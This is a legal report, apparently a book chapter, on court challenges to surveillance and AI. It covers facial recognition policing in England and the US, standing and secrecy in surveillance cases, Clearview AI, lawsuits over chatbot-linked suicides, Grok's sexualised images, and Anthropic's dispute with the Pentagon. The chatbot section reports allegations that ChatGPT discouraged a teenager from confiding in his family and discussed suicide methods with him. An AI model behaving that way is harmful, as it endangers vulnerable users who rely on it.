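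The Dutch government did not appeal against the SyRI judgment, and the system ended. Before the judgment, officials had begun drafting a bill on data sharing by partnerships between public bodies and, in some cases, private organisations. Ministers sent it to parliament in the spring of 2020, and it became law in 2024. Opponents called it "Super SyRI" because the partnerships can combine records and analyse them for signs of fraud and organised crime. The law differs from SyRI in naming the partnerships and their purposes and in adding some outside scrutiny.

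Russia changed nothing. A 2022 law already required its authorities to disregard Strasbourg judgments that took effect after mid-March of that year. After the funeral of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in March 2024, OVD-Info, a group that monitors political arrests, reported that police had used camera footage to trace and detain mourners. The judges in *Glukhin* had condemned a very similar practice eight months earlier.

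### Better rules or a template for growth

Claimants' lawyers can point to a change in how public bodies prepare. Before Bridges sued, a police force could run cameras for years without testing them for bias or defining who could be on a watchlist. Now even forces that nobody has sued publish policies, such as Devon & Cornwall Police, whose policy promises guidance for officers and information for the public. Police also publish lists of deployments, which most of the calculations above rely on.

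Critics of procedural review can cite the same documents. Duroy and Scheinin argued that governments treat a ruling as a set of instructions, and the Home Office's immigration paperwork looks very much like an example. Police in London scan many more people than South Wales Police did in its trial, against much longer watchlists, and they cite a judgment about the clarity of their policy as a reason for buying more cameras.

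These accounts are compatible. The rulings improved the rules, but there is little sign that the rules reduced the scanning. Scanning did lull in South Wales after 2020, which is the clearest possible example of a reduction, but the pandemic may explain it. The record also does not establish that the rulings caused the growth in scanning. Software became more accurate, ministers paid for vans, and the Metropolitan Police was expanding quickly before it knew whether it would win in court. Police might have expanded just as fast, with worse rules, if nobody had sued.

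Choosing between these possibilities would require comparison with a similar force that had the same software and budget but was not affected by any ruling. No such force exists in England and Wales, because the 2020 judgment applied to every force at once. The closest available comparison is with retrospective facial recognition, because the English judgments dealt only with live scanning, although *Glukhin* also concerned retrospective use in Russia. Police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST. If these searches grew as quickly as live scanning over the same years, the rulings were probably not the main cause of the growth in either. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a retrospective search needs no van or officers on the street.

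Internal minutes and drafts would help more, because they could show whether a force waited for a judgment before buying cameras or had already decided and asked its lawyers to write a policy that would survive a legal challenge. Records of how many deployments senior officers refused or moved, and how many names they removed from watchlists because of the new rules, would also be useful. Regular refusals would be good evidence that the rules restrain the police, while no refusals over hundreds of applications would suggest that officers treat the forms as a formality. The Metropolitan Police's public log lists only the deployments that went ahead.

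## Who can sue and what the court gets to see

Lawsuits sometimes reveal internal police minutes and drafts, but only if somebody is entitled to sue and the judge agrees to look at the documents. Courts differ widely on both points.

### Suing without proof of surveillance

Standing, the legal right to bring a case, usually requires claimants to show that the conduct they are challenging affected them personally. People who suspect an intelligence agency of reading their messages can rarely show this, because the agency keeps its targets secret.

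The European Court of Human Rights has relaxed the requirement for such cases, most clearly in *Zakharov v Russia* (2015). Russian law made mobile phone companies install equipment that gave the security services direct access to customers' calls. Roman Zakharov, a publisher, had no proof that anyone had listened to his calls, but the court heard his complaint and found a violation of Article 8.

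The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg asked whether Russia's surveillance law could affect the applicant. It could, because it covered everyone who used a mobile phone. The court also asked what remedies Russia offered. If a country gives people no effective way to challenge suspected surveillance, anyone the law could affect may complain to Strasbourg. If the country does offer one, applicants must show that something about their own situation puts them at risk of surveillance. A government can therefore make itself harder to sue in Strasbourg by giving people an effective way to challenge surveillance at home.

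The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier, in *Clapper v Amnesty International USA*. Amnesty's American branch, lawyers, journalists and others challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The claimants worked with people the government was likely to be interested in, and some had flown abroad to meet them rather than use the phone. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the claimants could not sue because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending".

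The majority saw a chain of guesses. The government would have to target the claimants' contacts, use this law rather than another power, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch the claimants' own words among them. Even if each step were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be only 59 per cent. Most people would call that a serious risk, but it is well short of certainty. The majority added that claimants could not create standing by paying for flights to avoid a harm that might never happen.

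The American rule has a reasonable purpose, since the Constitution gives federal courts power over actual disputes, and judges who heard every worried citizen would end up supervising the intelligence agencies in general. But the secrecy that hid the surveillance from the public also kept the claimants from proving their case. The ruling came in February 2013, a little over three months before the first of Edward Snowden's leaks. The majority took some comfort from the government's assurance that it would tell criminal defendants if it used such evidence against them, but prosecutors had not been doing so and started only later that year. Amnesty was also among the applicants in *Big Brother Watch*, so in Strasbourg it won a ruling on the same general kind of surveillance that its American branch could not get judges to examine.

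Standing has been less of an obstacle to challenging facial recognition in Britain, where the police use the cameras openly. Under the Human Rights Act, only a "victim" of a violation can sue, so a campaign group normally cannot sue over other people's privacy. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, therefore brought the London case in her own name, alongside Shaun Thompson. According to Holgate and Farbey, the police did not dispute that both were victims.

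### Closed hearings and confidential software

The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which the European Court of Human Rights has praised, can read the intelligence agencies' secret documents. But the agencies usually refuse to confirm or deny that they have watched anyone, so the tribunal often begins by assuming, in open court, that an agency did what the claimants allege, and both sides argue about whether that would be lawful. The tribunal then holds a closed session, without the claimants or their lawyers, to find out what happened. A barrister known as counsel to the tribunal may test the agency's evidence there, but does not act for the claimants.

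Complainants who lose learn only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour. This can mean that nobody intercepted their messages or that the interception was lawful.

In June 2015 the tribunal announced that GCHQ had broken its own rules in handling the communications of two organisations, the South African Legal Resources Centre and the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights. Nine days later it corrected the second name to Amnesty International. The claimants had seen none of the evidence, so they could not have spotted the mistake.

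Closed hearings can still bring secrets out. A closed hearing of this tribunal led to the release of the two-page note on obtaining material from foreign partners, which the government later turned into a public code. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that the UK's arrangements for receiving intercepted material from the United States had been unlawful until the claimants forced this disclosure, because the public had known too little about them, but had been lawful since.

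American courts have a blunter rule, the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm national security. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried to get around *Clapper* by arguing that it exchanges so many international messages that the National Security Agency must have copied some of them. An appeals court ended the case in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

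Freedom of information requests may not fill the gap. The Swiss association Digitale Gesellschaft asked the country's intelligence service for two documents about facial recognition software that searches stored data. In April 2026, the Federal Administrative Court ordered the service to release only the parts about the software's legal basis (*Facial recognition*, 2026). The exemption for documents on intelligence gathering applies even if the gathering is unlawful, and the court did not decide whether the service had an adequate legal basis for using the software.

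A closed court can read an agency's files, but a police force may never have held the details that its software supplier keeps secret. South Wales Police could not have shown the judges how NEC had trained its facial recognition software, because NEC had not told the force.

American courts have disagreed about how much this matters in criminal cases. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing offenders, although the company would not reveal how it calculated the score, but required written warnings about the score's limits. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga's lawyers details of the facial recognition software that police had used to identify him, including its error rates. The New Jersey approach is better, since a warning does not help anyone find a mistake. Protecting a company's commercial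 interests doesn't require total secrecy, because a judge can order disclosure to the other side's experts on condition that they keep the details confidential.

### Evidence the London judges turned away

In an English judicial review, the public body has a duty to explain its decision candidly, but the claimants have no automatic right to search its files. Judges mostly read written statements and rarely hear a witness questioned, so what they learn about a system depends largely on which statements they accept. In the London case they rejected many.

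Thompson and Carlo wanted to show that the police could put their cameras in almost any busy place. Their expert, Martin Utley, is a professor of operational research at University College London who normally works on health care. Using public data, he estimated that 47 per cent of London could count as a crime hotspot and that another 38 per cent was close enough to count as an access route, making 85 per cent in all.

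Lindsey Chiswick, the senior official in charge of the technology, replied that Utley's calculation had included the Thames and people's back gardens. The force's analysts found that hotspots covered 25 per cent of London, but only 7.6 per cent of London was both inside a hotspot and physically suitable for cameras. Utley then redid his calculation for only roads, paths and roadsides and got 62 per cent, of which 10 percentage points were access routes.

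These figures partly measure different things. The police's 7.6 per cent is a share of the whole city's surface, including rivers and private buildings, but a pedestrian would care more about the share of streets. The police's figures imply that about 30 per cent of the land in hotspots is suitable for cameras (7.6 ÷ 25). If the same is true elsewhere in London, hotspots contain about a quarter of all suitable places, before counting access routes.

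That still leaves a gap between the police's quarter and Utley's half. The wording of the policy may explain it, because a place can qualify through either its crime rate or how fast its crime is rising. If the top quarters on those two measures hardly overlapped, together they would cover nearly half the city.

The judges did not resolve the disagreement, because they refused to admit Utley's reports. Holgate and Farbey gave several reasons:

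- Utley had examined only one part of the policy, the definition of hotspots and access routes. He had not considered other limits on deployment, such as the rules on watchlists and the proportionality assessment.
- The size of the area does not decide whether a policy is lawful, and it resulted from a cut-off that the claimants had not challenged.
- The claimants' argument was about crowded places, but their solicitors had not asked Utley to analyse how many people pass through each area.
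- Courts admit expert evidence only if they reasonably need it to resolve the case. In a judicial review, this means that it must help with a point of law.

The judges were probably right on the claim before them, but they examined the evidence about crowds less strictly than the evidence about maps. Chiswick gave evidence that the cameras had scanned 97 faces a minute at a west London shopping centre and fewer than nine at Thornton Heath, in south London, and the judges praised this as "powerful". Chiswick accepted that crime and crowds often go together. The two examples prove that the police sometimes use the cameras in quiet places, but not how often. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists them among the evidence the judges accepted.

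Carlo's evidence fared little better than Utley's. The judges did not doubt that she knew a great deal about the cameras, which she had watched in use since 2017. But her lawyers had not put her forward as an expert, and experts must be objective, but she was campaigning against the policy. The judges therefore held that most of her first statement was inadmissible opinion, though they noted her factual evidence that she had seen officers stop Thompson and had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because of the cameras. They refused to admit two later statements.

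In one of the rejected statements, Carlo wrote that she had several times seen officers stop people for covering their faces near the cameras, and that one officer had called this suspicious while accepting that it was legal. Nobody else had offered this observation. She also said the warning signs were inadequate. The judges ruled that these points concerned how officers applied the policy, and the claimants had challenged only its wording.

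Holgate and Farbey also refused to admit Chiswick's last statement, because the two sides' argument had less and less to do with the case. They warned that irrelevant evidence wastes the court's time and forces opponents to spend money answering it. That concern is valid, particularly when one side is a police force. But because the judges excluded such evidence, no court has decided how much of London the cameras can reach, whether passers-by notice the signs or what happens to people who cover their faces. A challenge to how the police carry out particular deployments would make much of this evidence relevant.

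### Who pays for a test case

In England the losing side normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, which makes suing a police force risky for anyone with ordinary savings. Big Brother Watch took on that risk for Thompson and Carlo. In July 2025 it told supporters in *I didn’t want to do this* (2025) that it could have to pay the Metropolitan Police £70,000 if the case failed.

The claimants asked the court to limit their liability to the money they had raised for the case. Mrs Justice Farbey agreed to a cap, but not at that level. 11KBW (2025), the chambers of two of the police's barristers, reports that she thought the group could add money from its own reserves. She also observed that the police's spending on the case affected the resources available for front-line policing.

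Both sides could therefore fairly complain about the cost, but only the claimants might have had to drop the case because of it. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* credits hundreds of donors with making the case possible. According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), it was only the second major court challenge to live facial recognition in England and Wales, and civil liberties groups supported both.

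In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, but courts can order officials who lose a civil rights case to pay the claimant's legal fees. This makes it easier to find a lawyer for a strong claim. Even so, campaign groups have taken on several of the best-known facial recognition cases. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have backed a man arrested in Reno, Nevada, after a casino's software matched his face. These groups choose cases with sympathetic claimants and clear mistakes, so courts are more likely to see the worst errors than a system's ordinary operation.

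### One wrongful arrest at a time

American lawsuits over facial recognition are typically about a single arrest. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. The software also returned the Facebook profile of a different man, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026). Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank.

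Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case and held that Kilmer did not have immunity at this stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

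A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the claimant's account is true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer could still win on the evidence. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a clear warning to detectives, especially because Osorio says the police department's own policy treated a match only as a lead.

Meredith also saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the arrest warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. In the United States, an independent judge is supposed to review a police request for a warrant, but the judge usually sees only what the officer writes. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), describes a detective who told a judge that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence centre. According to the brief,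 the identification came from a facial recognition search that had produced photographs of several people, and the detective never mentioned the technology.

Claimants who get past the first stage can obtain documents and question officers under oath, which rarely happens in an English judicial review. In the Reno case, the arresting officer took full responsibility at a deposition (questioning under oath outside court) in January 2026, according to the amended complaint. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none. A judge could not have learned this from a police policy.

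The most far-reaching result so far came from Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after software had matched a blurred security picture to his driving licence photograph. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) says that officers later admitted the computer had made a mistake. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to new rules for its police:

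- They may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match.
- They may not put a matched person in a photo line-up unless independent evidence links that person to the crime. Software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well choose the same wrong person.
- They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
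- They must review every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Its rules govern what officers do after a match, which the English judgments barely cover. But the settlement came more than four years after the arrest, too late for Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police wrongly arrested her for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition match followed by a photo line-up.

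A judge might not have been able to impose such rules on Detroit. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a man police had put in a chokehold could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Robert Dillon may face the same obstacle. He lives more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and says that police there had him arrested because of a facial recognition match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the investigating officer left out evidence that would have cleared Dillon. He wants damages and an order requiring three law enforcement agencies to adopt policies and training for the technology, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*.

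CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years linked to the technology. The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that software led the police to them.

### A search of everyone near a bank

A criminal defendant can also challenge surveillance in court by asking a judge to exclude the evidence it produced. Okello Chatrie did this after police used phone location records to connect him to a May 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia.

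The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. They drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the building. Google gave them anonymous records of the 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of these users, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. Google then named three people the officers had picked, including Chatrie.

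In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that obtaining these location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Elena Kagan wrote for five of the nine justices, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to count and that Chatrie had given them to Google voluntarily. Kagan rejected both arguments because the Fourth Amendment applies however little information the police obtain, and people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary features of their phones. The records could place a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes, and police could search them for anyone, not only suspects.

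The justices did not decide whether searching everyone in an area can be reasonable. They sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether each step of the warrant was precise enough and based on sufficient grounds for suspicion. Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, thought the second and third steps were not precise enough, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). At those steps, officers rather than a judge chose whose movements and names to obtain. The English judges worried similarly about who chose the people on South Wales's watchlists.

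Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling. American courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police reasonably relied on a warrant, and the first judge in the case admitted the evidence on that basis even though she thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional. The ruling's practical effect is also uncertain. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but in July 2025, 11 months before the justices ruled, it moved the records onto users' own phones, and it says it can no longer provide them in response to such warrants.

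### Which route reveals more and which changes more

Individual claims reveal more about what officers do with a system's results. Osorio's case concerns one detective's decision, and the Reno officer had to answer questions about his own decision. But these cases show little about how often a system makes mistakes, because nobody has to count the matches that caused no trouble. Challenges to a whole policy can produce better statistics. The London case revealed the size of the watchlists and the number of people scanned. But those figures came largely from a public equality body that had joined the case, and the judges did not need them for their ruling.

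Challenges to a whole policy or law usually change more. The Court of Appeal's ruling against South Wales Police applied to every force in England and Wales, while the Detroit settlement binds one city. In Detroit, though, the settlement restricts officers more directly than any of the English rulings do, because the two sides could agree on rules that a judge might have had no power to impose. The Chatrie ruling covers the whole United States but leaves open the question that matters most to the other 18 people whose records Google handed over.

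Thompson's original claim challenged both his own stop and the policy behind it, so it could have combined the two approaches if the parties had not settled it.

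## Lawsuits involving private AI developers

Article 8 does not normally bind private companies, so people who sue AI developers have mostly relied on privacy and data protection statutes and on product liability, consumer protection and copyright law. Under most of these laws, the claimant has to show that the company broke a particular rule or caused a particular injury, and the company does not have to show that its system is necessary or proportionate.

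### Clearview in Britain

The American company Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. Its software copies pictures of people from public websites and measures each face. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025) describes a database of tens of billions of such images. A client uploads a picture of an unknown person and receives pictures of similar faces and related data about them.

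The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting UK residents' pictures and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview is more worried about the notice than the fine. Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business.

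Clearview argues that the regulator has no power over it. UK data protection law applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview says that it doesn't monitor anybody, and that it works for foreign police forces and security agencies. In 2023 a tribunal held that the regulator had no jurisdiction.

Upper Tribunal judges Williams, Church and Butler reversed that decision in October 2025. They held that automatically collecting and sorting data that someone may later use to profile a person can count as monitoring behaviour, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its clients. It still applied to Clearview even though the company worked for foreign governments.

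Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports the arguments as described by Privacy International, which supports the regulator. By that account, the appeal fails if Clearview itself monitors people, but if only its clients do, the judges must decide whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International says it does not, because only governments themselves can claim that protection.

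Even if the regulator wins, the case returns to the first tribunal, which must decide whether the fine and the notice were justified. More than four years after the fine, the lawyers were still arguing about who had jurisdiction over Clearview.

A company with a popular chatbot would find this defence harder to use. UK data protection law also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK, and the leading chatbots have British users.

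### What Clearview gave up in Illinois

Clearview's opponents had more success in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before capturing biometric data. On 28 May 2020 the ACLU, its Illinois branch and four other organisations sued under that law. According to the ACLU, they wanted Clearview to delete faceprints it had taken from Illinois residents without consent and to stop capturing new ones unless people agreed.

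A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the parties settled the following spring. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) made their agreement binding on 11 May 2022, but it contains no finding on whether Clearview had broken the law.

The order permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to the database. It also bars Clearview from serving state and local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years, until May 2027. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces, which puts the burden on them rather than on the company.

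The order leaves federal agencies and other states' governments free to use the database. In *In re*, an appeals court ruling on a separate case against Clearview, Hamilton (2026) notes that the company's only customers since the settlement, if not earlier, have been government agencies and their contractors. The settled lawsuit therefore closed most of the private market but left government use, the kind European courts have examined most closely.

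The separate case was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, here anyone in the country whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in the settlement it offered a payment worth 23 per cent of the company if it was sold or listed its shares, with a share of its revenue as a fallback. It accepted no further limits on its business. People whose faces Clearview had collected without permission would have profited if the company had grown.

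None of the class's eight original representatives agreed to this deal, so the lead lawyers found four others who would. A judge approved the deal, and two class members appealed. In July 2026, Hamilton and two colleagues cancelled the approval because Illinois residents would have received ten shares each and people in most other states only one, although nobody had represented the second group separately. The deal also left the database alone, but that was not why they cancelled the approval.

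The judges accepted that a settlement could be fair without limiting the database. They thought that Clearview was unlikely to surrender its business model and that a trial might use up its assets before it paid anyone. They also considered the claims from outside Illinois much weaker, because those states' laws did not specifically cover biometric data. This supports Ryder's argument for legislation, because Clearview did the same thing to people in every state, but the claimants with real bargaining power were those whose legislature had passed a biometric privacy law 12 years earlier.

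A California case may provide a further test. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that a jury trial is scheduled for 1 March 2027 on a 2021 complaint under the state's constitution and its privacy and consumer protection laws.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters. That October, Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. Her lawyers argued that the app was a defective product, that the company had been negligent, and that it had failed to warn parents and children of the danger.

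Product liability helps claimants because they may not have to prove that the company was careless. They still have to show that a design defect caused the injury. Character Technologies replied that the bots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. American courts had rejected many earlier attempts to hold musicians, film-makers and game publishers responsible for deaths that followed someone's use of their work.

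In May 2025, seven months after Garcia filed her claim, Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the language model's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

An American appeals court drew a similar distinction in 1991, when it rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass.

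A chatbot resembles the book when it explains how a medicine works in general, and the chart when it gives one patient a schedule to follow. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim about such a schedule. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a timetable for reducing her anti-seizure medication, and so in effect practised medicine without a licence.

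Conway's ruling left the matter open. It was a trial judge's decision on an early motion to dismiss, so it doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

Character Technologies changed its app without a court order. It announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued, and in October 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company made the second announcement a day after US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

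Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed suicide methods with him. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls, automatic refusal to discuss suicide methods, and regular audits by an independent monitor. The last request is unusual in a claim over one death because it would make a court supervise the product for all its users.

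OpenAI introduced parental controls within five weeks of the claim, again without a court order. The controls addressed one of the Raines' demands, but OpenAI decided how they worked and nobody outside the company had to check them. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI contested liability, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

Other families and users have continued to sue. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

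The product may have changed by the time a court hears such a claim. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a July 2026 lawsuit involving GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT in February. A jury can still award compensation for what an old model did, because the injury has already happened. An order to redesign a withdrawn model would achieve nothing, so claimants who want lasting changes have to ask for orders that also cover its successors.

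### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the beginning of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced many sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. xAI first limited image generation on the social network X to paying customers, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. By then, regulators in several countries had begun investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok.

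In March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam barred xAI from making sexualised images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, had brought the case under a fast procedure for interim orders. The order restricted one function of Grok, a frontier system, in one country and left the rest of the system available.

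Such a case is easier to prove than one about secret surveillance. Anyone with an account can try to make a prohibited image, so a claimant does not need the company's files to show that a safeguard has failed. The order can also remain in force after an update, because it prohibits a result rather than prescribing a technical method.

In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has similarly asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into its chatbot, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

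Two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports their argument that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. They also blame those design choices for the spread of child sexual abuse material on the companies' platforms. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports the allegation about "spicy mode". That feature would be important evidence because a company can more easily defend itself against misuse it failed to prevent than against misuse it designed for.

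xAI has meanwhile put the blame on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was facing lawsuits that argued the opposite. The two positions are less contradictory than they look. The person who asks for an illegal image can be responsible for the request, and the company for a design that fulfils it.

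### Anthropic against the US government

Anthropic was the claimant in the fastest of these disputes. Its contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to replace these limits with permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026.

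The next day President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. According to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received that designation.

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, alleging that the government was punishing it for its public statements and had given it no fair hearing. Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary order 17 days later. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her reasoning that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude". Because the government's measures went much further than that, she thought their purpose was to punish the company.

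Lin's ruling restrained the government but did not restrict any use of AI. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) suspended the ban and the designation, but it did not require the department to buy from Anthropic or stop it from switching suppliers. Lin delayed the order by seven days so the government could appeal. On 27 August, less than six months after Anthropic sued, she issued a final ruling in the company's favor on nearly all its claims.

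Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that Act go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

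The Washington judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The Act refers to people who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority held motive to be irrelevant. It was enough that the company might alter Claude so that it would not do what the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the Act to cover only deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

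CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson's objection is strong. On the majority's reading, a supplier that openly enforces an agreed limit on its product may count as a risk much as a foreign saboteur would. The majority's best argument is that a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that its supplier won't disable a function, whatever the supplier's reasons.

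The two courts also differed in how much they trusted the government. Lin rejected its case as an "empty invocation of national security", while the Washington majority said that national security assessments called for more deference. European governments have received similar deference in bulk interception cases.

The government's appeal against Lin's temporary order was still open in October, and Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the other case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

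The outcome matters for AI deployment, although neither court was asked to rule on a deployment. Anthropic's contract limited what a government could do with a powerful model when no statute specifically did. If the Washington ruling stands, insisting on such limits will be riskier for suppliers.

### Why some orders came quickly

| Dispute | Decision | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
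| ACLU and others against Clearview | Agreed order, May 2022 | 23 months | Who may use the database |
| Clearview class action | Approval of settlement cancelled, July 2026 | More than five years | Nothing yet |
| UK regulator and Clearview | Upper Tribunal confirms the regulator's power, October 2025 | About 40 months after the fine | Nothing yet |
| Garcia against Character Technologies | Most claims go ahead, May 2025 | Seven months | Nothing by order; the company later restricted minors and settled |
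| Offlimits against xAI | Interim order, March 2026 | Under three months after the scandal began | One function, in one country |
| Anthropic in California | Interim order, March 2026 | 17 days | The government's conduct |
| Anthropic in Washington | Ruling for the government, September 2026 | About six and a half months | Nothing; the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude |

Lin could act within 17 days because she only had to compare the government's publicly announced measures with the reasons it gave, which did not require understanding how Claude worked. Anthropic could also point to customers and contracts it was about to lose. People who challenge surveillance usually have neither a public measure nor an imminent loss to point to, which is partly why they rarely win interim relief.

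Money also helps plaintiffs. On the day it filed its complaint, Anthropic also filed a request for an immediate order, six sworn statements and more than two dozen exhibits. A bereaved parent or someone whose face is in a database could rarely afford to do the same.

### Orders against training or release

None of these rulings stopped or delayed the training or release of a frontier model. The Amsterdam order came closest, but it limited what an already released system could produce.

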